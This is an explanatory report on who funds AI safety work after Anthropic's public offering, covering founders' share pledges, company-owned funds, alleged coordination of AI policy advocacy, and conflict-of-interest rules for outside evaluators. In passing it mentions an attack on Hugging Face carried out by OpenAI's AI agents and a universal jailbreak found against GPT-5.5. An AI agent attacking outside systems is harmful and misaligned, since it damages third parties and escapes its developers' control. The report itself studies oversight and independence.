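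Anthropic describes the founders' pledge in its prospectus as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. Together they control 50.1% of shareholder votes through a special class of share, and each can keep a say in those votes with only 2% of the ordinary shares he or she held when Anthropic went public. A founder could therefore become a major donor to an organisation that evaluates Anthropic while still helping to control the company. METR would have to refuse money from a founder who worked at Anthropic, but an evaluator without such a ban could accept it.

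Many employees have also pledged shares, and the company has promised to match their gifts. Most of this money has not arrived, because many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

A small share of this money would be enough to change who pays for AI safety. Suppose the founders gave away a tenth of their $112 billion each year, or $11.2 billion. If they directed 11% of that to AI safety, and other donors kept giving the field about $1.8 billion a year, as in 2026, the founders would supply 40% of its funding. If they directed 16%, they would supply half. But they may give much more slowly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

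Coefficient may distribute some of the money. Smith says it is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for new AI wealth, alongside the OpenAI Foundation. Berger told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said he had basically no idea how much would come, because individual donors were making their own decisions. Coefficient will find it harder to stay independent of Anthropic if many of them choose it, because its budget would then depend on Anthropic's share price, whether or not Good Ventures owns any shares.

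TNW warns that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for scrutinising AI just as the need for scrutiny grew. The need would grow if a serious accident caused the fall, but if AI merely disappointed investors and companies built less of it, evaluators might have less to check. In either case, an organisation that had spent its money as fast as it came in would have to lay off staff.

### Money from the companies themselves

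In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offer price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund may receive another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline that Anthropic has not disclosed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund, the founders' pledge and the matching of employees' gifts would together devote roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes.

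The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, told Marketplace (*Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?*, 2026) that the fund would not have to give anything away and that Anthropic could take the money back. Ordinary foundations, by contrast, must give away 5% of their assets each year. Anthropic has yet to explain how it will govern the fund, so outsiders cannot tell who will choose the recipients.

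A grant from this fund would tie an evaluator more closely to Anthropic than a grant from Good Ventures would. Good Ventures makes its own decisions and would own less than 1% of Anthropic even if it held the whole donated stake. Anthropic would own the fund, so it could stop paying an evaluator whose report it disliked, as the factories in Gujarat could stop paying their auditors. A grant from a founder's personal foundation would fall somewhere between the two, because the company could not withdraw the money but someone who runs the company might.

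Anthropic has not said that the fund will pay for AI safety work. The uses it has mentioned include gifts to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help with AI's effects on jobs. Its earlier commitments had similar aims. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would give $200 million to help workers displaced by AI, starting with research on its effects. Anthropic also committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits. These grants do not buy influence over evaluators, but research on job losses can have the same problem as research on safety, because a company that sells AI has an interest in what researchers conclude about how AI harms workers.

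The OpenAI Foundation plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, perhaps a quarter of it to AI safety. The foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and owns a large stake in the company, so a grant to an organisation that tests OpenAI's models would raise much the same problem as a grant from Anthropic's fund to an organisation that tests Claude. A grant to an organisation that studied only other companies would be less worrying, although that organisation might be too harsh on OpenAI's competitors.

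The OpenAI Foundation hired one of Berger's colleagues, Jacob Trefethen, to lead its work on AI and disease, and Berger said the two large grantmakers compare notes. Sharing information may prevent them from paying twice for the same project, but if one rejects a group, the other may already know why when the group applies there.

### Selection that nobody plans

In early 2026, before Anthropic went public, a critic within effective altruism argued that Anthropic's wealth could weaken oversight even if every donor acted in good faith. The movement had encouraged people to work on AI safety, and some of them had joined Anthropic and become rich. They would now donate through advisers and funds that the movement had built, including to organisations that monitor Anthropic.

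The donors would support work they believe in. Many would like to fund evaluations that fit Anthropic's own safety policy, or research that makes its models more reliable, and fewer would want to pay for a campaign to halt the development of models like Claude. Over time, organisations doing the evaluations and reliability research would grow faster than those campaigning for a halt, without anyone having asked a researcher to change a finding.

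A small difference in growth can give one side of a debate much more money within a few years. Suppose two groups of organisations start with equal budgets, and one supports Anthropic's general approach while the other wants binding limits on the company. If the first group's budget grows by 20% a year and the second's by 5%, the first will have about two-thirds of the money after five years. A newcomer to the field would then find more jobs and published work on the first group's side, and might mistake this for a consensus.

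The critic anticipated the objection that Anthropic's employees disagree with one another and that some will fund the company's opponents. The argument holds if there is a general tendency among employees, even if they don't all agree. A harder objection to answer is that people may join Anthropic because they already hold these beliefs, and might have given to the same organisations even if they had never owned shares. To separate the two explanations, someone could compare employees' donations with those of people who have similar views and incomes but no stake in an AI company.

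People who promise their Anthropic shares to charity still have an interest in the share price. One employee who had pledged half of their shares wrote that having this money depend on the company's success was still a source of bias. Someone who cares deeply about malaria or animal suffering may want the share price to rise as much as someone who hopes to buy a bigger house.

The critic offered several predictions for the following five years:

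- Money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits.
- Organisations that have called for binding limits on frontier AI will grow more slowly than the field's average.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or from outside the industry.

The critic would concede if more than half of the field's funding came from outside the industry and organisations produced findings that led to binding limits on Anthropic. Many outcomes would meet neither condition, so the argument could still be unsettled in 2031.

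The first prediction tests only how much Anthropic money the field receives, not whether the money changes anything. The second is more useful, but it could also come true because donors think campaigns for binding limits are less likely to succeed. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic's employees supported groups running these campaigns less than other safety donors did. METR's $71 million in new commitments is an early sign against the third, although there are no comparable figures for its competitors and METR might qualify for the exception.

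### Public money and a second large grantmaker

Governments could reduce the field's dependence on AI wealth, because a parliament can fund an evaluator whatever happens to Anthropic's shares. But Berger told Smith that government institutes in several countries have had trouble keeping their staff, and politicians can cut a budget for their own reasons. Foundations with older fortunes can help too, and some already support METR. The Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan foundations have begun to fund work on AI safety or governance.

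A philanthropic adviser has proposed creating a second grantmaker as large as Coefficient, instead of doubling Coefficient's size. He had heard organisations ask in strategy meetings what Coefficient would think of a plan. With two large funders, an organisation that one programme officer turned down could try elsewhere, and a scandal at one funder would do less damage to the field. The adviser disclosed that he runs a fund and a business advising donors, so he could gain from the change. However, he is not the only source for grantees' worries about depending on Coefficient.

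More funders also make it more likely that someone will pay for a harmful project. If each funder has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it and they decide independently, the chance that at least one approves is 10% with one funder, 19% with two and 41% with five. Funders can reduce this risk by sharing their concerns before they decide, though this makes their opinions somewhat less independent. New grantmakers would also be less experienced, and might recruit many of their staff from Coefficient.

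A second grantmaker that relied on Anthropic's founders would give applicants another opinion, but its budget would rise and fall with the same share price. It could avoid this by selling the donated shares soon after receiving them and buying a broad mix of investments, as could the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's stake. Grantees would then no longer have a financial reason to hope that Anthropic did well. The grantmaker would still care about its donors' views, however, and by selling it might give up a large gain that could have paid for more safety work.

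## Claims that shared funders coordinate AI policy work

Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn, two of AI safety's main donors, also fund policy work. Their money supports think tanks and campaign groups, and has paid people working in Congress and in newsrooms through fellowships. Critics suspect that seemingly independent groups are following a single plan set by these donors.

Groups can plan together without orders from a donor, and they often do so openly, for instance when they write a joint letter. A donor can also direct several groups that never speak to each other. A common donor is poor evidence of either, because the large donors fund so many groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round alone recommended grants to 89 organisations, which makes 3,916 pairs with a donor in common. Better evidence would show how the groups came to act alike:

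| Evidence | What would suggest hidden coordination | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint drafting | Groups publish the same text as if each had written it | They worked on a bill or letter together and said so |
| Instructions | A donor tells a group what to support or when to act | The donor gives advice that the group can ignore |
| Conditions on grants | The money depends on taking a position | The grant pays for work on a topic and leaves the conclusion open |
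| Timing | People act on news before it is public | They all react to the same event |

### Fellows and think tanks in Washington

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped create the year before with nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Three senators who led the Senate majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had one who came straight from OpenAI.

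Open Philanthropy also funded the think tanks that advised Congress. In spring 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity, to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. Open Philanthropy had also given Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million in two grants since 2019.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. The senators' offices that commented said senators or senior staff made the decisions, and one said its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

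But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also said the fellowship valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. This suggests that candidates were selected for their interests, though not for their opinions. A donor who funds enough people with that interest can change what Congress discusses without telling any of them what to write. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would therefore neglect present harms such as biased systems and misinformation.

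Horizon listed its fellows on its website and Open Philanthropy described the programme on its own site, so Lazzaro (2023) went too far in writing in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" in Washington. Still, someone who met a Horizon fellow in a senator's office might not have known who paid for the post. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight wanted a stricter rule barring fellows from working on issues where their funder has policy interests.

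The report's best evidence of private drafting concerns RAND. In April 2023, the month of the AI grant, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed several members of a network of policy groups a plan to require licences for advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said he made this request because the draft was not final, and that Open Philanthropy's money did not affect its recommendations.

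The email shows a researcher at a funded think tank quietly promoting a policy, but not that the donor asked him to. Matheny could spend the money as he liked, which makes it an unlikely way to buy one particular proposal. People with ties to Open Philanthropy also disagreed about licensing. Matheny and OpenAI's Sam Altman recommended it to Congress, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

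Two senior figures had ties to Anthropic, which were much rarer than grants. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, was one of Anthropic's four directors, and Matheny had just become one of its five trustees. Open Philanthropy said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's post for conflicts. Neither reply removes the conflict of interest, because a director has a duty to the company even if he owns no shares. Politico reported no case in which either man used his position to align Anthropic's lobbying with a grantee's, but both were well placed to do so.

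In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI, including the requirement that developers of the most powerful models report to the government. Think tanks in Washington commonly draft policy with the officials they advise. RAND's role made its funding more important to disclose, but it was not evidence that Open Philanthropy, one of its funders, had influenced the text.

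The same month, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the new US AI Safety Institute. They worried that NIST would fund outside research on AI safety without a clear process for choosing it, and complained that findings in the field were often self-referential. NIST replied that it had made no decisions and was exploring a competitive process. The committee's complaint would apply even if nobody gave the research groups orders, because several like-minded groups may provide little more than one independent opinion.

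Paul Christiano's appointment raised a similar worry. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST employees had threatened to resign if he joined the institute, because they thought his links to effective altruism would compromise its objectivity. The commerce secretary appointed him the institute's head of AI safety the next month. There is no public evidence that a donor arranged this, and he was among the best-known researchers on the subject. But he had founded the organisation where METR began, so he had good reason to stay out of any decision about METR's work for the government.

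### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI had its own suspicions about who was behind its critics. Elon Musk had sued the company over its plan to become a for-profit business, and in 2025 its lawyers used the case to subpoena nonprofits that had criticised that plan or campaigned for AI regulation. NBC News found that at least seven had received subpoenas, including Encode, which had campaigned for California's AI safety law, and the Midas Project, a small watchdog.

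OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing these groups. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in court, which raised questions about who was funding its work. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home. The subpoena demanded his private messages about the California law, which had little to do with Musk's lawsuit.

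Both Encode and the Midas Project said that Musk did not fund them, and no public evidence contradicts them. His closest link to either group is through the Future of Life Institute, which he gave money to in 2015 and which Encode lists among its supporters. But the institute has since received a far larger gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and a decade-old donation to one group is hardly evidence that the donor directs another.

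Encode's brief publicly supported Musk, so OpenAI had some reason to ask about a connection between them. But Encode and Musk may simply have agreed that OpenAI should stay under nonprofit control. OpenAI could have tested its suspicion by requesting only records of payments from Musk and messages with his staff. By also asking for messages about legislation, it gave small groups a reason to fear that criticising the company would lead to legal costs.

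### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The accusations intensified sharply in September 2026, after Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Trump adviser David Sacks argued that organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for regulation that would handicap the United States (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Trump posted that the public would soon find out that those who warned of disaster were working for people who did not wish America well (Mother Jones, *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained*, 2026). The post did not name those people.

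A more specific memo circulated in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the memo's author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House, although AFP later called it a White House memo. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and listed Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. He called the links between Amodei, his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, "the Anthropic knot".

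The marriage is real, but Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024. The claim about Amodei is exaggerated. He was an early supporter, but other people founded the movement's main organisations, and both Amodeis have since distanced themselves from effective altruism. None of this is evidence that anyone in the family told a campaign group what to do. According to Curi and Caputo, much of the memo concerned veganism, abortion and rights for digital minds. Those topics might turn conservatives against the movement, but they are irrelevant to who coordinates AI policy.

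Sacks was right that donors in this field pay for persuasion as well as research. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups had backed influencers' videos about the dangers of AI. A sponsor who approves a script has much more control over the message than a foundation that pays a scholar's salary. Viewers need to know who paid for such a video and whether the sponsor saw it before release.

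Some of Trump's allies also wondered whether Humans First, a conservative campaign, was a front for wealthy donors. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports their suspicion and describes the role of effective altruists in the group's origins. In May, the group published a letter asking Trump to have the most powerful new AI models examined and approved before release. More than 60 of his supporters signed it, including Steve Bannon. If effective altruists started the group and hid their part in it, critics could fairly object to that, but the letter would still express Bannon's own opinion.

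### An open letter and a resignation

The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, makes the most detailed case that there was a planned campaign. Its account begins with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the government to slow down the automation of AI development. METR and Redwood Research published their report on the attack in August. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Amodei's essay followed four days later. The Stanford Review concludes that effective altruists orchestrated these events.

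Guidelight and Encode did help to organise the letter, and they said so publicly. To show that effective altruists were behind it, the Stanford Review traces the personal and financial links of both groups. The links vary a lot in quality:

- Guidelight's chief executive, Page Hedley, did work at Longview Philanthropy, a major safety funder. But the article adds that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, which closed in 2022, two years before Hedley's time there.
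- Steven Adler, also of Guidelight, used to work at the Roots of Progress Institute. That institute promotes technological progress, so the job is odd evidence that he wants to slow AI down.
- Two of Encode's supporters are the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The article says Tallinn founded and leads both, but he is one of several founders of the institute, and the physicist Max Tegmark is its president.
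- The article repeatedly cites accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, which anyone can open, including the movement's critics.

The order of events is also weak evidence of coordination. Everything on the list came after a real attack that alarmed people at the companies, and nobody claims effective altruists staged it. Later steps also followed from earlier ones. For example, Coxon cited the attack when explaining why he thought companies might now agree to slow down. The Stanford Review presents no message, draft or grant condition in which a donor asked for any of these steps.

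Coxon's resignation is better evidence of coordination. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread on X, using an account that was less than a week old and had no followers. According to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter that defends Sacks, the first three people to repost the thread with comments were Encode's Nathan Calvin, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, all within 15 minutes. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion column (Wilcox, 2026), adds that the communications firm DEY was seeking interviews for Coxon.

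At least some of the three probably knew the thread was coming, though one of them could have read the newspaper's story and gone looking for Coxon's account. Coxon clearly planned the announcement with the newspaper and probably had help from people who wanted it to spread, so those who thought the thread had spread by chance were probably mistaken. People who resign in protest often arrange publicity like this, and it does not make their warning insincere.

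Amuse on X tries to connect this to the donors by listing the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations, which include $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. It admits that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Learning who hired DEY, and whether a donor knew in advance, would reveal more than further grant records.

The financial motive is also unclear. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, and a viral thread accusing the company of gambling with lives was bad publicity two months before it sold shares to the public. Critics answer that frightening people leads to regulation, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. That could be true of some rules, but Coxon thought the leading American companies should agree to pace their work, which would slow Anthropic along with its main competitors.

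Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and shares many of the campaigners' fears, offers another argument against the idea that the warnings are marketing. He says that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their employees from talking about human extinction, and that a company that wanted to spread fear would let them talk. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly endorsed Coxon's warning within an hour and a half and kept his job. A company may also restrain its staff for legal reasons while its chief executive issues his own warnings.

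### Journalists on fellowships

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters for three months and then places them in a newsroom for nine, according to its *Fellowship* page. Past hosts include CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, and it plans to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027, beginning with $480,000 for an NPR video podcast (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

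Tarbell depends heavily on Coefficient, which has supplied 89% of the roughly $26 million Tarbell has received since 2022, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of grants. Most of Coefficient's $23.1 million came in a single $16.8 million grant in February 2026. Tallinn supplied another 8% of the total.

The first dispute concerned NBC News, which had a Tarbell fellow on its staff. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that OpenAI complained about an article NBC published in October 2025. NBC had disclosed that Tarbell paid the fellow's salary and that the Future of Life Institute, a critic of the AI companies, partly funded Tarbell, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The institute has given only $150,000, under 1% of Tarbell's money.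 To tell readers who mainly paid for the fellowship, NBC needed to name Coefficient.

Tarbell says it keeps a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work, that host newsrooms have full control, and that it does not choose fellows for their ideology. A firewall can stop a donor from ordering an article, but it has less effect on who becomes a fellow and what they learn in training, because Tarbell still decides both. *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, from the newsletter Amuse on X, says Tarbell's published criteria for grants count "catalyzing policy change" as a sign of success and favour outlets that decision-makers read. It calls this "a lobbying operation with bylines". The criteria as quoted don't favour any particular policy, and many investigative reporters hope their work will change something. But the criteria do show that Tarbell wants to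 influence politics as well as inform readers.

The same newsletter accuses Tarbell's fellows of running a campaign against Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who briefly resigned in November 2026 after a report on Chinese spying. On 9 November, Transformer's editor called for Huang to resign. The next day, four of Tarbell's 24 fellows published articles about the affair, each in a different outlet. The newsletter does not describe any of these articles as calling for Huang to resign. It describes one as arguing that his conduct had endangered America's position in AI, and the others as covering the risks, the effect on chip policy and the background of a person in the story.

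Four articles in one day would not be surprising even if the fellows never spoke to each other. Suppose each of the 24 had a one in ten chance of publishing something about the affair on any given weekday. Four or more would publish on the same day about 21% of the time, and the chance of at least one such day in two working weeks would be 91%. News also arrives in bursts, which makes clusters even more common. Articles that used the same unusual wording or made the same mistake would be stronger evidence of coordination. Two of the fellows quoted the same expert, whose think tank shares two donors with Tarbell, but reporters on deadline often call the same few people.

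An editor could test for slant by removing the bylines from articles by Tarbell fellows and articles by other journalists on the same subjects in the same outlets, then asking readers with different views of AI to judge how fair each article is. This would show whether the fellows differ from their colleagues, but not whether any difference came from their training or from how they were selected.

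The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in September with *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). Moskovitz and Tallinn did invest early in Anthropic, and Tarbell bans money from AI companies but not from people who own shares in them. But the word "allies", like Kevin Bass's claim about METR, suggests that the donors want to help Anthropic, even though some of the groups they have funded attack the company.

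On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, joined a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build AI that the company itself had called dangerous (Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026)). The center also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. If the allegation is true, it also counts against the theory that Anthropic wants as much regulation as it can get. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI, and an xAI co-founder signed the statement. The signatories also included two Nobel laureates and people who want AI to advance faster.

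### The accusers' ties

The people who accuse AI safety groups of coordination also have donors and friends, and the timing of their accusations can also look convenient. As a venture capitalist, David Sacks may gain if AI companies face fewer rules. He also edited the Stanford Review as a student, and he and the Review made their accusations at about the same time. That tie and the timing would suggest a joint campaign by the Review's own method, but a simpler explanation is that both dislike effective altruism and were reacting to the same news.

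There is better evidence of coordination within the government. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy, and the memo a week later supplied arguments and phrases for doing so. That alone is not improper, since officials of one administration are supposed to work together. The memo also cannot have prompted the first newspaper stories about effective altruism and Anthropic, which came out before it began to circulate. Still, anyone who calls the advocates' publicity a plot should either call this campaign a plot too or drop the word for both.

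Industry donors coordinate most openly in elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, the Stanford Review traces most of the Jobs and Democracy PAC's money to Public First, which Anthropic primarily funds. Donors to such committees know what position they are funding, and the committee chooses which candidates to help, so nobody has to infer a common purpose from friendships or the timing of posts. Anthropic's gifts to Public First are therefore much stronger evidence of an attempt to shape AI law than Moskovitz's grants to a journalism fellowship are.

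Support for the same policy is not evidence that either side is following shared orders. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* notes that national security hawks, like effective altruists, tend to favour limits on selling advanced chips to China. The hawks mainly fear China's army, and they would probably want the limits even if Coefficient had never funded anyone.

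### How effective altruists replied

Leaders of the effective altruism movement responded by explaining themselves more. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" to be misunderstood and that it could explain them better. He saw the attention as a chance to open up. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can said it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, even if its story sometimes went untold.

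Pointing out that the movement has no leader is a fair reply to people who imagine a chain of command, but a weaker one to people who worry about money, because most of the movement's AI groups could still need to please the same donor.

Robinson also objected to treating effective altruism and AI safety as the same thing, and said global health had received much more of the money for many years. That may have been true in the past, but it was probably out of date for Coefficient, the movement's largest funder, by the time he spoke. About half of what Coefficient planned to give away in 2026 was for AI and biosecurity.

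The philosopher Peter Singer at first took the Defense Department's slogan for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he replied that donors had given more than $2.6 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, which estimates that the money will save over 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to those who call effective altruism a cult that prefers shrimp to families, but it does not address who pays for AI policy work. A critic could admire those charities and still want Horizon to publish its accounts.

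The policies these groups support were popular despite the attacks. Mowshowitz cites a national poll from the autumn in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. In another, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, although AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance. The pollsters asked about AI, not about who funds its critics, so the results cannot show whether the accusations reduced trust in safety groups.

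## Rules proposed and adopted for independent evaluators

Evaluators can more easily answer accusations about their donors and friends if they follow public rules. By late 2026, several evaluators had published rules, researchers had proposed stricter ones, and AI companies had written their own terms into contracts. Most of these rules cover money, and few cover friendships or shared donors.

### What each remedy can fix

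Each remedy works against some of the routes by which a tie can bias an evaluator and leaves others open.

| Remedy | What it mainly prevents | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden ties, though not their influence | Readers often misjudge how much a tie matters |
| Recusal | Leniency towards friends, and personal gain | The team may lose its best expert |
| Refusing company money | Hope of further fees | The evaluator needs donors, and still needs access |
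| Spreading donors | Selection by one funder | Fundraising takes time, and donors may think alike |
| Selling equity | Gain from a higher share price | Hope of a future job remains |
| Guaranteed access | Fear that the company will shut the evaluator out | It needs a law or a binding contract |
| Publication without company approval | Suppressed findings | The company may share less to begin with |
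| Pooled payment with assigned evaluators | Competition to please clients | Someone neutral must choose among qualified evaluators |
| Public evaluators | Dependence on fees and donors | Governments can cut budgets, and access may be voluntary |

These remedies do little about beliefs that a whole field shares, and some make other problems worse. An evaluator that refuses company money depends more on donors, and its costs are rising. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report that several AI agents cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits to test on a single benchmark. An evaluator that refused free credits as well as fees would have to raise that money elsewhere.

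Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, because philanthropy is too small and unpredictable to support enough evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum would recruit the first members and provide the initial money. A common fund would prevent any one company from punishing a critical evaluator by withholding its fee. But the Forum is the companies' own industry body, so they could still favor evaluators who are lenient with all of them. The fund would be safer if a separate body chose the evaluator for each job, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

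Government funding does not guarantee access either. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI describes its agreements with the American and British government institutes as voluntary. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. Although the institute did not need OpenAI's money, it still relied on the company to provide the right version in time.

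### Rules that evaluators set for themselves

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, charges AI companies for its work. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older industries, and generally asks for market rates until some better system exists. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four limits:

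- Apollo refuses work if the pay is "contingent upon the outcome of our work".
- It takes no "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation stays out of Apollo's evaluation of it.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results.

The first rule prevents a company from paying extra for a good result, but it doesn't remove the evaluator's hope of being hired again, which was enough to corrupt auditors in Gujarat. Apollo could weaken that incentive by signing contracts for several evaluations at once, so that it wouldn't immediately lose a client over one harsh report.

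The second rule stops a company from adding a large gift to a modest fee. It does not mention investors who own shares in the company. That could matter more now, because Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose that can take outside investment.

The third rule covers only money. An Apollo researcher whose husband owned OpenAI shares would probably have a financial interest in OpenAI, but one who shared a house with an OpenAI employee might not. Apollo published only some details of its policy, so it may have internal rules on friends and partners. METR discloses more about such ties and refuses all company fees.

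Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, adopted a policy in September 2025 that gives managers 48 hours to disclose a romantic or sexual relationship with anyone in their reporting line. It also requires disclosure or recusal for certain relationships that affect hiring, internships or grants. This workplace policy mainly addresses power over colleagues and applicants, but an evaluator could apply the same deadline to its staff's relationships with employees of a company it tests.

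The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets "minimum operating conditions" for an evaluation. Evaluators who adopt it answer a list of questions about how they worked and what conflicts of interest they had. Adoption is voluntary, and the standard does not determine who pays for the evaluation. It is useful because readers can compare an evaluation's conditions with a published minimum.

The standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five to test its Astra model before release, and SecureBio received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and disclosed the shortfall. Without the standard, a reader might not have known whether four days was normal or far too short.

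Disclosure did not get SecureBio more time, though. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". The forum's members would have more bargaining power if they all refused evaluations shorter than an agreed minimum. A company in a hurry could still hire someone outside the forum, and the public might then get a worse evaluation or none.

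### A proposal for professional auditing

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". He announced it in January 2026 (Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*) alongside *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper he wrote with people from dozens of organisations.

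The paper proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. It also proposes cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between a company and an auditor. A waiting period before an audit gives old loyalties time to fade, and one afterwards makes it harder for a company to reward a friendly auditor with a job. If the wait after an audit were long enough to make a pending job offer unattractive, it would also address Bak-Coleman's objection that AEF-1 overlooks such offers.

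Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for the auditor that asks for the least access. An accreditation programme would license auditors for particular kinds of work and could revoke their licences. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The new body would be a nonprofit, and its standards would need final government approval.

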